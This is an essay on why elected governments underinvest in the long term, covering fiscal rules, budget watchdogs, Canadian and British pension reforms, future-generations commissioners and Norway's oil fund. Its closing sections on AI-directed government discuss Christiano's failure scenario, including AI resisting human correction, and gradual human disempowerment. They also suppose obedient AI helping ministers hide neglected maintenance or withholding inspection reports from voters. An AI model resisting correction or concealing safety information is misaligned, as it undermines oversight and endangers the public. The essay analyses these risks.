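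A government can also comply with a fiscal rule on paper by hiding some of its spending. Suppose the deficit limit is 3 percent of GDP and a government plans to borrow 3.5 percent. It can pay its contractors in January instead of December, or give a project to a state-owned company whose debts don't count towards the limit. Gian Maria Milesi-Ferretti showed in a 2004 model that a rule may produce such "creative accounting" instead of real restraint when outsiders can't easily check the budget. Rogoff warned that blocking one form of election-year manipulation can push leaders towards a more wasteful one, and his warning applies here too.

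If a government has to make real savings, investment is often easy to cut, and de Haan and colleagues found that governments did cut it after elections. For example, if a government that spends 3 percent of GDP on investment must save 1 percent of GDP and takes half of that from investment, its investment budget falls by a sixth.

Better design may reduce this risk. Martín Ardanaz and colleagues found in 2021 that when governments made large budget cuts, public investment fell by about 10 percent on average in countries with rigid fiscal rules, and by a similar amount in countries with none. It did not clearly fall in countries with flexible rules, such as those that treat investment differently from other spending. Rigid rules therefore did not seem to make the cuts to investment worse, but they did not protect investment either. Countries that choose flexible rules may also value investment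 more to begin with.

Germany changed its fiscal rules in 2025, partly to allow more public investment. Its constitution limits the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for booms and recessions) to 0.35 percent of GDP, and the change created a €500 billion infrastructure fund outside this limit. Such a fund increases investment only if it pays for projects that the main budget would not have covered. If ministers move existing projects into it, they can use the money freed in the main budget for tax cuts.

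A fiscal rule that exempts only investment could also encourage a government to build new flood defences while neglecting old ones, because much of the upkeep counts as current spending.

The Italian result is similarly ambiguous. Towns lost nothing if mayors responded to the rule by spreading the same projects more evenly over the term, but if mayors cancelled projects, the rule reduced long-term investment along with the budget cycle.

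### Independent forecasts

A budget watchdog, or fiscal council, is a public body that assesses the government's finances without taking orders from ministers. Many councils check or produce economic forecasts, and some judge whether the government is obeying its fiscal rules. Councils usually cannot change the budget.

The influence of fiscal councils depends on how other people use the information they publish. In the models of Rogoff and of Shi and Svensson, governments gain from pre-election spending because voters can't see what it will cost until after the vote. A council can reveal some of that cost before the vote.

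For example, suppose a finance minister forecasts growth of 3 percent and a deficit of 2.5 percent of GDP, within a 3 percent limit. The fiscal council expects growth of only 1.5 percent. If each point of lost growth adds half a point to the deficit, the deficit will be 2.5 + 0.5 × 1.5, or 3.25 percent. Without the council, voters would learn this only when the accounts came out, perhaps after they had re-elected the minister.

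Official forecasts tend to be too optimistic. In a 2011 study of 33 countries, Jeffrey Frankel found that governments overestimated their budget balances by an average of 0.2 percent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 percent two years ahead and 1.5 percent three years ahead. Chile, where independent experts supply key assumptions such as the long-run price of copper, did not show this bias.

Roel Beetsma and colleagues found in 2019 that countries with fiscal councils had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, and complied more with their fiscal rules. This suggests that councils help, but governments that want to be honest about their budgets are also more likely to create one. A stronger test would look at election years. Deficits in those years tend to exceed the IMF's forecasts, so researchers could check whether the overshoot is smaller in countries that have a council, and whether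 it shrank after they created one.

Across 99 countries, those with weak outside monitoring of fiscal rules had about 0.10 fewer rules in force before presidential elections, while those with strong monitoring had no significant fall. But before legislative elections the estimated fall was almost the same in both groups (0.05 fewer rules), so it isn't clear that monitoring explains the difference seen before presidential elections.

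Governments can ignore or weaken a council. In September 2022 the British government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the country's fiscal watchdog. Its borrowing costs rose sharply, and it abandoned most of the cuts within weeks. Investors reacted to the size of the cuts as well as to the missing forecast, so the episode is only weak evidence that avoiding a watchdog raises borrowing costs. Hungary's government faced no comparable penalty when it removed its fiscal council's staff after the council criticised its plans in 2010.

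A fiscal council that looks only at deficits and debt may report that the public finances have improved when a government has merely cancelled repairs to its flood defences. For voters to see the added risk, someone would also have to publish the condition of the defences and the damage a flood would now cause.

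## Institutions designed to give the long term a voice

Central banks, fiscal rules and budget watchdogs mostly restrain governments, but building flood defences requires a government to act and to charge people years before they benefit. Some elected governments have managed this with pensions, and several countries have created bodies to represent people who cannot vote yet.

The evidence is mostly case studies from a few countries. They can show how a decision came about, including who objected and what they settled for, but not how often the same arrangement would work elsewhere or what those countries would have done without it.

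### How governments have made people pay early

In *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs identifies three hurdles to long-term investment. The first two are electoral risk and the difficulty of predicting a policy's effects. The third is that a country's institutions must be able to hold interest groups to a bargain over time, when those groups would prefer to make somebody else pay.

Suppose employers expect pension taxes to triple over thirty years. They could pay more now into a fund whose returns would hold taxes down later. But they would do better if the government promised to cut future pensions, which would cost them nothing today. Jacobs expects employers to accept the investment only when the people who would lose from cuts can block the cuts.

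This is roughly what happened in Britain. Thatcher's 1986 pension reform mostly deferred the losses, but it began as a plan for investment. Her government first proposed replacing the state earnings-related pension with compulsory private saving. Firms that ran their own pension schemes would immediately have paid 3 percentage points more in payroll tax. In return, employers and workers would have avoided a rise in the cost of state pensions from 2 percent of earnings in 1991 to 10.6 percent in 2033. Employers objected to paying early. Because the cabinet had a large majority, it could cut future pensions without the consent of unions or pensioners, which gave employers much of the long-term saving without the upfront cost.

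Canada did the opposite. In the mid-1990s, actuaries projected that the Canada Pension Plan, which workers and employers pay into, would have to raise its contribution rate from 5.6 to 14.2 percent of covered earnings by 2030 or go bankrupt. There was no immediate crisis. According to a Library of Parliament paper from the time, the fund would run out in just under twenty years.

Any change needed the agreement of two-thirds of the provinces, representing two-thirds of the population. Ontario had more than a third of the population, so no change could pass without its agreement. Quebec ran a parallel plan that the federal government wanted to keep similar to its own, which gave Quebec an effective veto too. Ontario's conservative government, which was close to business, wanted to cut benefits and cap contributions at 10 percent. Quebec's government, which had links to the unions, rejected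 most cuts and wanted contributions to rise gradually. Each government was trying to protect its own supporters at the expense of the other's.

They settled on a reform neither had asked for, which would nearly double the contribution rate in six years, to 9.9 percent, and modestly reduce benefits. The plan would invest the surplus and use the returns to help pay pensions for decades without raising the rate again.

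The *33rd Actuarial Report supplementing the Revised 32nd Actuarial Report* (2026), from Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, projects that in 2050 the plan will pay out C$197 billion and collect C$170 billion in contributions. It also projects C$153 billion in investment income that year, about 18 percent of which would cover the gap. Without the fund, contributions would have to be 11 percent of covered earnings.

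The reform took effect in 1998, but its payoff has been slow, since benefits are not expected to exceed contributions until 2027. The payoff may also be smaller than the actuaries expected. They had projected that paying for pensions out of current contributions would take 14.2 percent of earnings by 2030, and the projection is now 9.85 percent. The reform explains part of the difference, because it trimmed benefits and widened the earnings on which people pay contributions, but even a well-documented pension scheme is hard to predict over thirty years.

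Jacobs points to the divided opposition to explain why the government took the political risk. Two right-wing parties were competing for the same votes, and the governing Liberals won the 1997 federal election, a few months after the deal, with 38 percent of the vote. The reform's low visibility may have mattered as much. *Sustaining Public Pensions in Canada* (2003) describes the reform as attracting little notice or controversy, even though the heaviest burden of higher contributions fell on workers with below-average incomes.

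The same paper describes a second reform from the same period, the Seniors Benefit, which would have reorganised payments to the elderly and given more to poorer pensioners. Critics on the left and right attacked it, and the federal government abandoned it. This fits poorly with Jacobs's theory, under which moving money between groups should be easier where power is concentrated, because the federal government could have passed the reform without the provinces. One pair of reforms can't settle the matter, but it suggests that the number of vetoes is only part of the explanation.

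In 2026 Canada decided to take some of the benefits of the fund's success sooner by cutting the contribution rate from 9.9 to 9.5 percent from January 2027. Someone earning C$63,500 and their employer will each pay C$120 a year less. The government explained the cut by saying that many Canadians "continue to face affordability pressures" (quoted in Daily Hive, *Canadian paycheques to increase as feds cut contribution rate for major benefit*, 2026).

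The plan remains sustainable, since OSFI puts the minimum rate it needs at about 9.2 percent. But the margin above that minimum falls from about 0.7 percentage points to 0.3, and projected assets are 8 percent lower in 2050 and 30 percent lower in 2100. The change may be a reasonable way to share a surplus with the people who paid for it, but it also gives voters a benefit they will see on their payslips and leaves later contributors with a smaller margin of safety. The finance ministers agreed to it unanimously, so the vetoes that helped to create the fund did not stop them from drawing on it.

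### What the pension cases leave open

Jacobs chose reforms in which the government already had some protection from voters, so that he could study what else mattered. His comparison therefore cannot test whether that protection is necessary. The protection came from a divided opposition in Britain and Canada, and from a funding crisis in the United States that made painful measures easier to justify. With a definition this broad, a researcher could probably find some protection after the fact in any reform that passed.

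He also studied only what governments decided, not whether the investments lasted. The 1983 American reform was meant to last until 2060, but more recent official projections show Social Security's retirement fund running out in the early 2030s. Some critics argue that the fund's surpluses made it easier for the government to borrow elsewhere. If so, the country saved less than the pension accounts suggest.

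Jacobs suggests that governments may find it easier to invest against physical damage, such as flooding, than in pensions, because they can't shift a flood onto another group as easily as a tax. But disaster relief does shift much of the cost of a flood from riverside households to taxpayers in general. Flood defences may also have less organised support, because pensioners and employers know that pension policy affects them and have organisations to bargain for them, whereas the people a flood will hit in fifteen years may not have moved to the area yet.

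### Representatives for people who cannot vote yet

Several countries have tried to fill this gap by giving someone the job of representing later generations.

| Country | Body | Main powers | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Committee for the Future, made up of 17 members of parliament, created in 1993 | Studies long-term questions and replies to a report on the future that each government must produce | Permanent since 2000 |
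| Israel | Commissioner for Future Generations, created in 2001 | Could demand information from the government and comment on bills, which in practice could delay them | Parliament appointed no successor after 2006 and abolished the post in 2010 |
| Hungary | Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, in office from 2008 | Could investigate complaints, demand information and intervene in court cases | Since 2012, a deputy within the general ombudsman's office, with weaker powers |
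| Wales | Future Generations Commissioner, in office from 2016 | Advises public bodies, reviews their conduct and makes recommendations they must answer | Still in place |

Wales has gone furthest in legislating for the long term. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the ability of later generations to meet theirs. They must also consider how to prevent problems from occurring or getting worse. The Future Generations Commissioner can review how a body is carrying out these duties, and the body must either follow the Commissioner's recommendations or explain why not. The Auditor General examines whether bodies are applying the Act's principles.

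*Fit for the Future?* (2026), the most thorough recent assessment, by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd (the Welsh parliament), found that progress had been mixed and too slow. In 2025 the Auditor General had reported that the Act was influencing longer-term planning and daily decisions, but that some public bodies gave it little or no explicit consideration. The Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended", and the health service in particular needed to do more.

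The finding on prevention matters most for things like flood defences. The Auditor General recommended that the Welsh Government find out how much public bodies invest in prevention and protect that spending locally. The government rejected the recommendation, and the committee asked it to reconsider. So ten years after the Act passed, the government still lacked a good account of how much Wales was spending on prevention.

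The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) reports that all 13 local boards that bring public services together are now working on climate risk assessments, up from half before the Commissioner's 2025 report. The Commissioner's office also says that public bodies have accepted or adopted more than half of that report's recommendations. These are the office's own figures, and a body can accept a recommendation or assess a risk without spending anything on it. Several witnesses told the committee that it is hard to show that the Act caused any particular decision.

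The proposed M4 relief road around Newport illustrates the difficulty. Mark Drakeford, then first minister, cancelled it in 2019, citing cost and environmental damage. The Commissioner of the time had opposed the road, but a government worried about the cost might have cancelled it anyway. The argument returned in October 2026 under a new Plaid Cymru government, and the current Commissioner, Derek Walker, urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*).

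The government ordered an 18-month study of road improvements in the area, but *A U-turn too far* (Black, 2026) reports that it ruled out the original route. Labour, now in opposition, is calling for a relief road again. The Commissioner could make the case in public but had no power to decide the outcome.

Finland's committee has even less formal power. It rarely handles bills, so there are few decisions in which to trace its influence. Its advantage is that its members are elected politicians who also vote on ordinary legislation. They may use what they learn on the committee when they vote, though nobody has a good measure of whether they do.

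### Why strong guardians tend to lose their powers

A body that can block a government's plans is harder to ignore than one that can only advise, but the government also has a reason to remove it. Israel's commissioner for future generations could hold up a bill by asking for time to study it, and members of parliament complained about the cost and the interference. Hungary's commissioner could side with local residents against a development that ministers wanted. Both offices lost most or all of their power within about ten years.

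Legal protection helps only if the government can't change the law. In Hungary, the governing party won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and used it to write a new constitution, which merged the office into a larger one.

In *Representing future generations*, a talk from the start of the coronavirus pandemic, the philosopher Tyler John similarly warns that governments would probably repeal the strongest reforms if those reforms passed today. Weak institutions can be abolished too. John also mentions the US Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995 even though it only did research for Congress and could not block anything. There are few cases to judge from, but an institution's survival may depend less on its strength than on whether it has allies who would make it hard to abolish.

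Governments can also weaken a body without abolishing it. The Welsh Commissioner's office costs about £1.6 million a year, or roughly £1 for every £19,000 of public spending it is meant to influence. Accounting rules prevent it from carrying money over into the next year to pay for formal reviews, which are among its most effective tools. The Senedd committee called this unacceptable and wants the parliament, rather than ministers, to eventually appoint and fund the Commissioner.

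The committee also wants the next government to consider letting the Commissioner take public bodies to court. That would answer the common complaint that the Act can't be enforced, but it would make the office more like the Hungarian one. The office would also need people to defend it, and the committee found that few people in Wales have heard of the Act. Having parliament appoint the Commissioner would give only limited protection, because a government with a majority there could still get its way, and Israel's parliament itself abolished the equivalent post.

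### Norway's oil money

Norway instead limited how quickly governments can spend its oil and gas revenue. The state puts the net revenue into a fund that invests only abroad. Under a guideline adopted in 2001, governments may spend, on average over time, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. They first set this limit at 4 percent of the fund's value and lowered it to 3 percent in 2017.

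Suppose high gas prices bring in an extra 1,000 billion kroner in the year before an election. Without the guideline, the government could spend all of it before the vote. Under the guideline, the money goes into the fund and allows about 30 billion kroner more spending a year indefinitely, so later governments get most of the benefit.

The guideline isn't a law, and governments may spend more in a recession. It has lasted because most parties support it. A few months after introducing it, Labour suffered its worst election result in more than seventy years, although voters had many other complaints. The centre-right government that followed kept the guideline, which is better evidence of its durability than if Labour had stayed in power and kept it.

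The guideline has also become much easier to follow. At the end of 2001 the fund held about 620 billion kroner, so 4 percent was roughly 25 billion. By late 2025 it held about 20,000 billion, and 3 percent was 600 billion. Even allowing for inflation, Norwegian politicians have had far more to spend almost every year while obeying the rule. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence of how politicians would behave in a country that had to make cuts first.

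The Canadian oil province of Alberta shows that a savings fund alone is not enough. In 1976 it began putting 30 percent of its resource revenue into a fund, but it halved that share in the early 1980s, when money became tighter, and stopped contributing in 1987. Comparing Alberta with Norway can't show that the spending guideline made the difference, because the two differ in too many other ways. Norway is a country with its own currency, for instance, and it started saving later, when it could learn from others' mistakes.

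A fund of this kind also protects only financial wealth. A Norwegian government could follow the guideline for decades and still let its flood defences decay, because the fund may not invest in Norway and the guideline doesn't govern what the annual transfer pays for.

### Asking people to speak for the future

Researchers in Japan have tried to change how people think about such decisions, in a programme called Future Design. In a typical experiment, groups of three choose between two options, one of which pays the group more but leaves less for the next group. In a study that Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues published in 2017, 28 percent of ordinary groups chose the option that left more for the next group. The share was 60 percent among groups in which one member was assigned to speak for later groups.

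The effect is large for such a small change. Only one member of the group had to take on the role, so the representative may have swayed the others by argument as well as casting a vote. But telling someone to represent the future also signals which choice the researchers consider responsible, and some participants may have gone along with it for that reason. The stakes were also small, and nobody had to explain the decision to voters afterwards.

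Some Japanese towns have tried the method on real questions. In 2015, residents of Yahaba in northern Japan discussed the town's plans in groups, and half of the groups spoke as if they were living there in 2060. Those groups gave more priority to problems that would take a long time to solve than the other groups did. Workshops like this show that ordinary residents can take on the role. However, the people who attend are unlikely to be typical, and a town council still has to fund the plans.

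Running the experiment on binding decisions would be more informative. A council could randomly choose which of its committees include a member who represents the residents of 2060, then compare how much each committee spends on upkeep over the next few years.

### Proposals for reform

John looked at about forty ways to make governments less short-sighted and recommended three that governments could adopt soon. One is a public research institute, independent of ministers, that would study the long-term effects of policies and record which politicians supported them. The record could matter for elections, because voters can't credit politicians for flood defences if nobody remembers which politicians supported them.

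The second is a "posterity impact assessment", which would require the government to set out a bill's long-term effects before it passes. A British bill backed by Lord Bird, which did not become law, would have covered the next 25 years. John objects to any time limit, because a government could push the costs just beyond it. A 25-year limit would still cover most of the effects an incumbent is tempted to neglect, and forecasts beyond that may be too uncertain to constrain anyone. A greater danger is that officials would fill in the form and carry on as before. One environmental group told the Senedd committee that the Welsh Act often leads to "tick-box exercises".

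John's third proposal is a futures assembly, in which randomly chosen citizens hear from experts and advise the government on behalf of later generations. The members would not need donations or votes, and they would serve short, well-paid terms to make them harder to corrupt. He expects governments to find it embarrassing to ignore a representative sample of the public, but embarrassment does not always deter them. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' climate convention "without filter", and his government then dropped or diluted many of them.

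Governments have tried things similar to all three and found them workable. John's description of them as very strongly supported by evidence is true only in that sense. There is much less evidence that any of them has increased long-term investment. John is more cautious about longer terms of office and about giving parents extra votes to cast for their children. He thinks modest reforms will be too weak in the long run and suggests studying bolder ones, including a legislative chamber for the future and a court that could strike down laws for harming later generations.

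### The democratic objection

A court of that kind would let unelected people overrule a government on behalf of future people, who can't say what they want. Voters will complain if an ordinary representative misjudges what they want, but future people can't, so a guardian may end up defending her own opinions in their name. With the Newport motorway, for example, one person may think that later generations will be grateful for lower emissions, and another that they will want a road that works. Both are guessing, and residents stuck in traffic may reasonably ask why either guess should count for more than their votes.

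Defenders of such bodies can reply that democracies already give unelected judges and central bankers a good deal of power. Present voters also impose burdens on later generations without asking them, so leaving everything to elections isn't neutral. This is fair, but the argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. A central bank has a narrow target, and anyone can check whether inflation is near it. A mandate to protect the interests of future generations covers almost everything a government does, and the results may not be known for fifty years.

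The objection is therefore weakest where a guardian's job is narrow and people can check the work. An official who had to publish the condition of every flood defence, and the expected cost of neglecting it, would take no decision away from voters. An official who could order repairs would take away a small decision, and parliament could set the standard in advance. A general veto over policy would need much more justification than the record of these institutions provides.

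## Arguments about governments that direct obedient AI

Central banks, fiscal rules and commissioners for future generations limit what a government may do or change who has a say in its decisions. Capable AI would instead let a government do more with the powers it already has, though it would still face the same elections.

The argument that governments directing obedient AI would still face electoral pressure has to be pieced together from several sources, most of which are about other subjects.

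### Goals that are easy to measure

*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) summarises the AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 account of how advanced AI could go badly wrong without any sudden catastrophe. On this account, people already find it easier to pursue goals they can measure than goals they can't, and machine learning widens the gap because a system can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever ones raise the score. This method is good for discovering which message will make someone vote for a candidate, but poor for helping that person work out whether the candidate would create the kind of society they want.

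Christiano expects people to give AI systems goals that stand in for what people care about, such as reducing reported crimes instead of reducing crime. These goals would work well enough for a while. By the time they no longer matched what people wanted, AI would be running so much of policing, legislation and the market that people could not take back control.

Christiano's account assumes that nobody has solved the alignment problem, so developers can build AI that pursues a measurable target but not AI that reliably tries to do what people mean. Obedient AI would reliably try to do what people mean. If a minister asked it to keep a town safe from floods for fifty years, it would work on exactly that. The account therefore does not show that obedient AI would favour quick results.

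Clarke lists five mechanisms that could stop people from changing course even if they saw that things were going wrong. The first is competition over short-term aims, including re-election. A government that sees the danger and declines to use AI may fall behind on those aims and lose office to a less scrupulous rival. Clarke gives the example of a police chief who realises that crime-prediction software is biased, but who would have to report more crime, and damage his career, if he gave it up.

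The other four mechanisms are lobbying by people who profit from the systems, honest disagreement about whether anything is wrong, dependence on AI that nobody can replace, and resistance by the AI itself. Obedience removes the last of these. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on Clarke's post, thought dependence and resistance were the main reasons to expect people to get stuck. If he is right, short-sighted government with obedient AI would be easier to reverse than the outcome Clarke describes, because a later government could give the AI different instructions.

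Clarke worries in a footnote that the failure could happen even if AI reliably tried to do what people want, but leaves the possibility "for another time". The case for it is that obedient AI does what a government asks, but the government may not ask for what its voters would want on reflection. Elections are supposed to prevent that mismatch, and American disaster spending suggests that they do it badly.

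The second gap can exist without AI. Clarke describes CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and that influences officers' pay and promotion. In one year reported crime in New York was down 80 percent, but officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40 percent. These figures are rough and come from a podcast, but the officers evidently understood what their superiors were rewarding. Obedient AI would have produced the same result if those superiors had asked it for lower reported crime.

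### What it costs a government to hold back

Clarke's point about competition holds whether or not the AI is obedient. Suppose using AI to time and target benefits adds 3 points to an incumbent's margin, and margins otherwise vary around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. Incumbents who don't use it would win half their elections, while those who do would win about 62 percent. After three elections, 24 percent of the users would still be in office, compared with 12.5 percent of the others. Elections would favour the users even if no politician changed her mind about AI.

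It would take experiments to establish whether there is an advantage and how large it is. The argument also conflates declining to use AI with declining to use it for quick results. A leader could refuse to time her tax cuts for the election and still use AI to build flood defences cheaply and explain them to voters. She would be at a disadvantage only if this won fewer votes than the timed tax cuts would have. Clarke's reasoning makes it likely that governments will use AI, but it gives little indication of what they will use it for.

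Adding a condition to the plan it asks for can't help a party win. If one party asks its AI for the plan that will win the most votes, and another asks for the most popular plan that also protects the long term, the second party can at best match the first. It will do so only if the first party's plan already includes the flood defences. Otherwise it loses votes at every election.

### Friedman's prediction

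Dubois reports that in 1971 Milton Friedman predicted "with great confidence" that the United States would have a four-year cycle under two conditions. The authorities would have to know very precisely what their monetary and fiscal decisions would do in the short term, and there could be no strict, well-enforced rule to hold them back. Unemployment would be lowest in presidential election years, and inflation would peak the year after.

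Friedman was better known for arguing that monetary policy works with long and unpredictable delays, so he did not think the conditions he was describing existed. His remark fits one explanation for why economists have found so few election-year booms, which is that governments cannot time them. If that explanation is right, AI that forecast the economy accurately would make these booms possible.

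However, the government would have to know more than everyone else. In Nordhaus's model, a boom requires inflation that firms and workers did not expect. Suppose a government uses precise forecasts to raise inflation from 3 to 5 percent just before a vote. If firms and workers still expect 3 percent, the surprise is 2 points. If their own AI systems forecast the increase and lead them to expect 4.5 percent, the surprise is only half a point. Output then rises a quarter as much, although prices rise just as fast.

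Friedman's reasoning applies better to taxes and payments, which win votes even when people expect them. A government that knew which households were undecided, and when before the vote a payment would have the most effect, could win the same votes with less money. His second condition would still matter, because many countries now have fiscal rules. AI could help a finance ministry find ways around such a rule, but it could also help auditors detect those workarounds.

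### When better tools would help the long term

AI could also make flood defences cheaper to design and build, and show voters how much protection they get for their money. Whether this outweighs the effect of making short-term results cheaper depends on how voters respond.

Suppose a government has $100 million to divide between visible spending and flood defences, and wants only votes:

votes = √(visible results) + c × √(flood protection)

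The square roots mean that either kind of result must quadruple to win twice as many votes. The number c is the credit that voters give for protection they have not yet needed, as a share of what they would give on reflection. If a million dollars buys *a* units of visible results or *b* units of protection, the government wins most votes when

share spent on flood defences = c²b / (a + c²b)

If both kinds of result cost the same and voters gave full credit, the government would spend half the money on each. If c is only 0.2, it spends $3.8 million on flood defences. That is close to preparedness's 3 percent or so of American disaster spending, though many other things affect the real figure. AI could then change the outcome in several ways:

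| What AI changes | Spending on flood defences | Units of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.8 million | 3.8 |
| Both kinds of result become twice as cheap | $3.8 million | 7.7 |
| Only visible results become cheaper, by a factor of four | $1.0 million | 1.0 |
| Visible results become four times as cheap and protection twice as cheap | $2.0 million | 3.9 |
| Both become twice as cheap, and voters give twice as much credit for protection | $13.8 million | 27.6 |

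If AI improves everything equally, the town gets twice as much protection, even though the government is as biased as before. Protection falls only if AI is much better at producing what voters can see. Credit has the most influence because it is squared in the formula, so doubling it offsets a fourfold fall in the cost of visible results.

With more credit, a government also loses a smaller share of the votes from its spending if it does the right thing and splits the money evenly. When c is 0.2, an even split would win 17 percent fewer of these votes than the split that maximises them. When c is 0.4, it would win 8 percent fewer.

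The square roots are an assumption, and a different curve can change the answer. If votes rose with the logarithm of each result, the split would depend only on credit, not on costs. If the votes gained from visible results levelled off even faster, making those results cheaper would free money for flood defences.

AI can't make tax cuts cheaper, because giving a household $100 costs $100 however good the technology is. If AI halves the cost of flood protection and the alternative is tax cuts, spending on flood protection in this example rises from $3.8 million to $7.4 million. Better targeting of tax cuts has the opposite effect, because money that reaches only undecided voters wins more votes per dollar.

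So the outcome depends largely on whether AI can increase the credit voters give for long-term investment. It might do this by estimating how much damage a new flood wall will prevent in each street, or by reporting the wall's condition every month. But voters have less reason to trust these reports if the AI obeys the government. Suppose voters think a town's defences are equally likely to be sound or unsound. If the AI will call them sound whenever a minister tells it to, a good report leaves the chance that they are sound at 50 percent. If ministers cannot instruct the AI and it is right nine times out of ten, a good report raises that chance to 90 percent.

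A government that wants credit for long-term investment therefore has a reason to let someone else, such as a budget watchdog, direct the AI that assesses its work. That reason doesn't apply to a government that expects to win re-election by cutting taxes, and such a government may prefer to have no assessment at all.

### How strong the pressure is

Critics of Christiano's account doubt that there is much pressure to pursue measurable goals. Governments often ignore economists' long-standing advice on how to raise GDP, even though GDP is about as easy to measure as anything in politics. Few voters read legislation closely enough to make politicians perfect it for re-election. If AI makes countries much richer, governments may also have more room for waste and less need to win votes with every decision.

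Christiano's argument requires only that people with measurable goals get better at reaching them than everyone else does, and so gain a growing share of resources and influence, even if competition becomes no fiercer. A party can use polls to check within days whether an announcement helps it win the next election, but it has no comparable test of whether the country will be well prepared for 2060.

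The critics also argue that those who pursue the wrong measure suffer for it. A firm that pursues revenue growth regardless of losses may go bankrupt, and a firm that pursues growth it can sustain will outlast it. This is a good argument about firms, but it is weaker for governments, because a flood may expose a neglected wall fifteen years later, when the minister responsible has retired and her successor gets the blame.

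Another objection is that AI able to reason well about the whole world should also understand and follow a vague instruction, so it would not need crude targets. This is true by assumption if the AI is obedient. Any pressure towards measurable goals must then come from the people giving the instructions, so the dispute depends on what politicians want and what they think will keep them in office.

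Governments have never needed AI to send out cheques before an election, yet election-year budget swings are small, usually less than 1 percent of GDP. This is some evidence that more than poor tools holds governments back. The restraint could be fiscal rules, voters who dislike deficits, or politicians who don't want to govern that way. Most of the Canadian local politicians in the bridge survey chose the bridge that would last, and obedient AI would serve politicians like them as well as it would serve those who want quick results.

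But AI could weaken some of these restraints. Voters who dislike deficits can punish only the borrowing they know about, so a government gains most by cutting things they won't miss before the election. Finding such cuts now takes a lot of detailed work. Obedient AI could sort ten thousand maintenance jobs by how long each could wait before anyone noticed, and inspections of flood defences would probably come near the top of the list. A human official given that task might object, leak it to a newspaper or do it badly on purpose. If a minister asked, the same system could instead sort the jobs by how many lives each protects.

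The small size of past budget cycles is therefore good evidence that governments do not use the budget to win every vote they can. It is weaker evidence about neglect that voters cannot see, because budget totals don't measure it. AI might make such neglect much easier.

### If governments need their citizens less

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that elections will keep deciding who governs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) question this in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work, without any AI seizing power.

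Citizens influence a government by voting, and also because it needs them to pay taxes, serve in the army and the police, and run the courts and ministries. Suppose $80 of every $100 in revenue comes from taxes on wages. If a tenth of workers stop working in protest, the government loses $8. If AI companies supply most of the revenue and taxes on wages supply only $10, the same protest costs the government $1. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their people. Elections might continue in a country funded mostly by AI companies but give citizens less influence.

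The argument applies even if AI is fully obedient, because a government with AI soldiers and officials that did exactly what it told them would depend less on the consent of human soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to push aside those who resist the change, which is similar to Clarke's point about governments that decline to use AI.

Norway shows that a government can receive a great deal of money from oil, rather than from its citizens' work, and still be held to account by elections. But Norway was an established democracy before it found oil, and its government still relies on Norwegians to teach, nurse and police. AI could replace that work as well as the taxes citizens pay, so the comparison is only partly reassuring. The argument seems most plausible for countries where elections are already weak, and it assumes that citizens who can still vote will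 not do so in time to protect their position.

There is little evidence that governments would become less short-sighted if elections stopped holding them to account, even though they would no longer have to impress voters by polling day. Brazilian mayors who could not run again stole more, and Chinese officials who never faced voters built roads rather than sewage works. In emerging and developing countries, budgets loosened before elections by similar amounts whether or not the government was democratic. A country could therefore keep increasing spending before elections that no longer held anyone to account.

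Governments would also have less reason to invest for the long term. When a flood ruins a town today, the government loses taxpayers and workers. A government that needed neither would have less to lose, and would protect the town only if it cared about the residents or feared losing their votes.

### Honest advisers for voters

The main reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people would foresee their loss of influence and oppose it. If AI systems honestly served individuals, a voter could ask her AI where a proposed change in government would lead. If the answer was that people like her would lose all influence, she would vote against the change. This wouldn't require public spirit, because voters, shareholders and politicians would all want to keep their own power. People who find this convincing worry more that a few humans will use AI to seize power than that humans in general will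 lose it.

Advisers of this kind could also help with short-sightedness. Respondents in Gilens and colleagues' experiment rewarded a governor much more for prevention than for relief. If half of voters knew about her relief spending, only about 8 percent would need to know about the prevention for it to win her as many votes. Survey answers probably exaggerate the real effect on votes, but the comparison suggests that easily available, reliable information could change which policy wins more votes.

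A personal adviser might also be easier to believe than a politician. In Jacobs and Matthews's experiment, people with little trust in government were the ones put off by a long wait for benefits. They might accept the wait if their own adviser had checked the plan.

But an adviser cannot make a voter care about the answer. If she wants money now, an adviser that serves her faithfully will help her find the party offering the largest tax cut. Learning how well preparation works made little difference to how Bechtel and Mannino's respondents divided money between preparedness and relief. Good advice can also go unused for other reasons. Governments have had detailed scientific reports on climate change for decades and have done much less than those reports show is needed. Flood defences are easier in one respect, because a town can benefit from its own wall whatever other countries do.

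Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI that can speak for individuals, but they don't think that aligning each system with its user is enough. Companies and governments would have AI too, and could usually afford better systems. Someone who sues a large company today will probably have the weaker legal team, but both teams are human, and a clever lawyer sometimes wins even when the company spends more. Such wins might become rare if the quality of each side's argument depended on how much computing power it could buy. A company's AI systems could also share a single plan, whereas millions of personal advisers would work for people who want different things.

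This objection is convincing for lawsuits, lobbying and negotiations, where the stronger side can turn its advantage into a better result. It applies less to voting, because each ballot counts the same however much computing power the voter can afford. An adviser can help a voter without out-arguing the government's AI about everything. It may only have to give her a true answer to a narrow question, such as whether the government has maintained the flood defences on her river. The government could still use its AI to try to talk her out of that answer, and if the AI were persuasive enough, the objection would be convincing for voting too.

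The larger difficulty is that the adviser needs evidence. However capable and honest it is, it can't tell her that the wall is cracking if the only inspection reports are on a government computer and the AI that wrote them won't show them to anyone without a minister's permission.

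## Evidence on what AI changes for voters and governments

No study has observed an elected government directing highly capable AI across several elections, because such AI is too new. Researchers have studied narrower questions, such as whether AI can give far-sighted advice, how far ahead it can forecast and how much it can change what voters think. Governments have also evaluated AI in their own offices. Much of this work used models from 2024 and 2025, which are much less capable than today's best.

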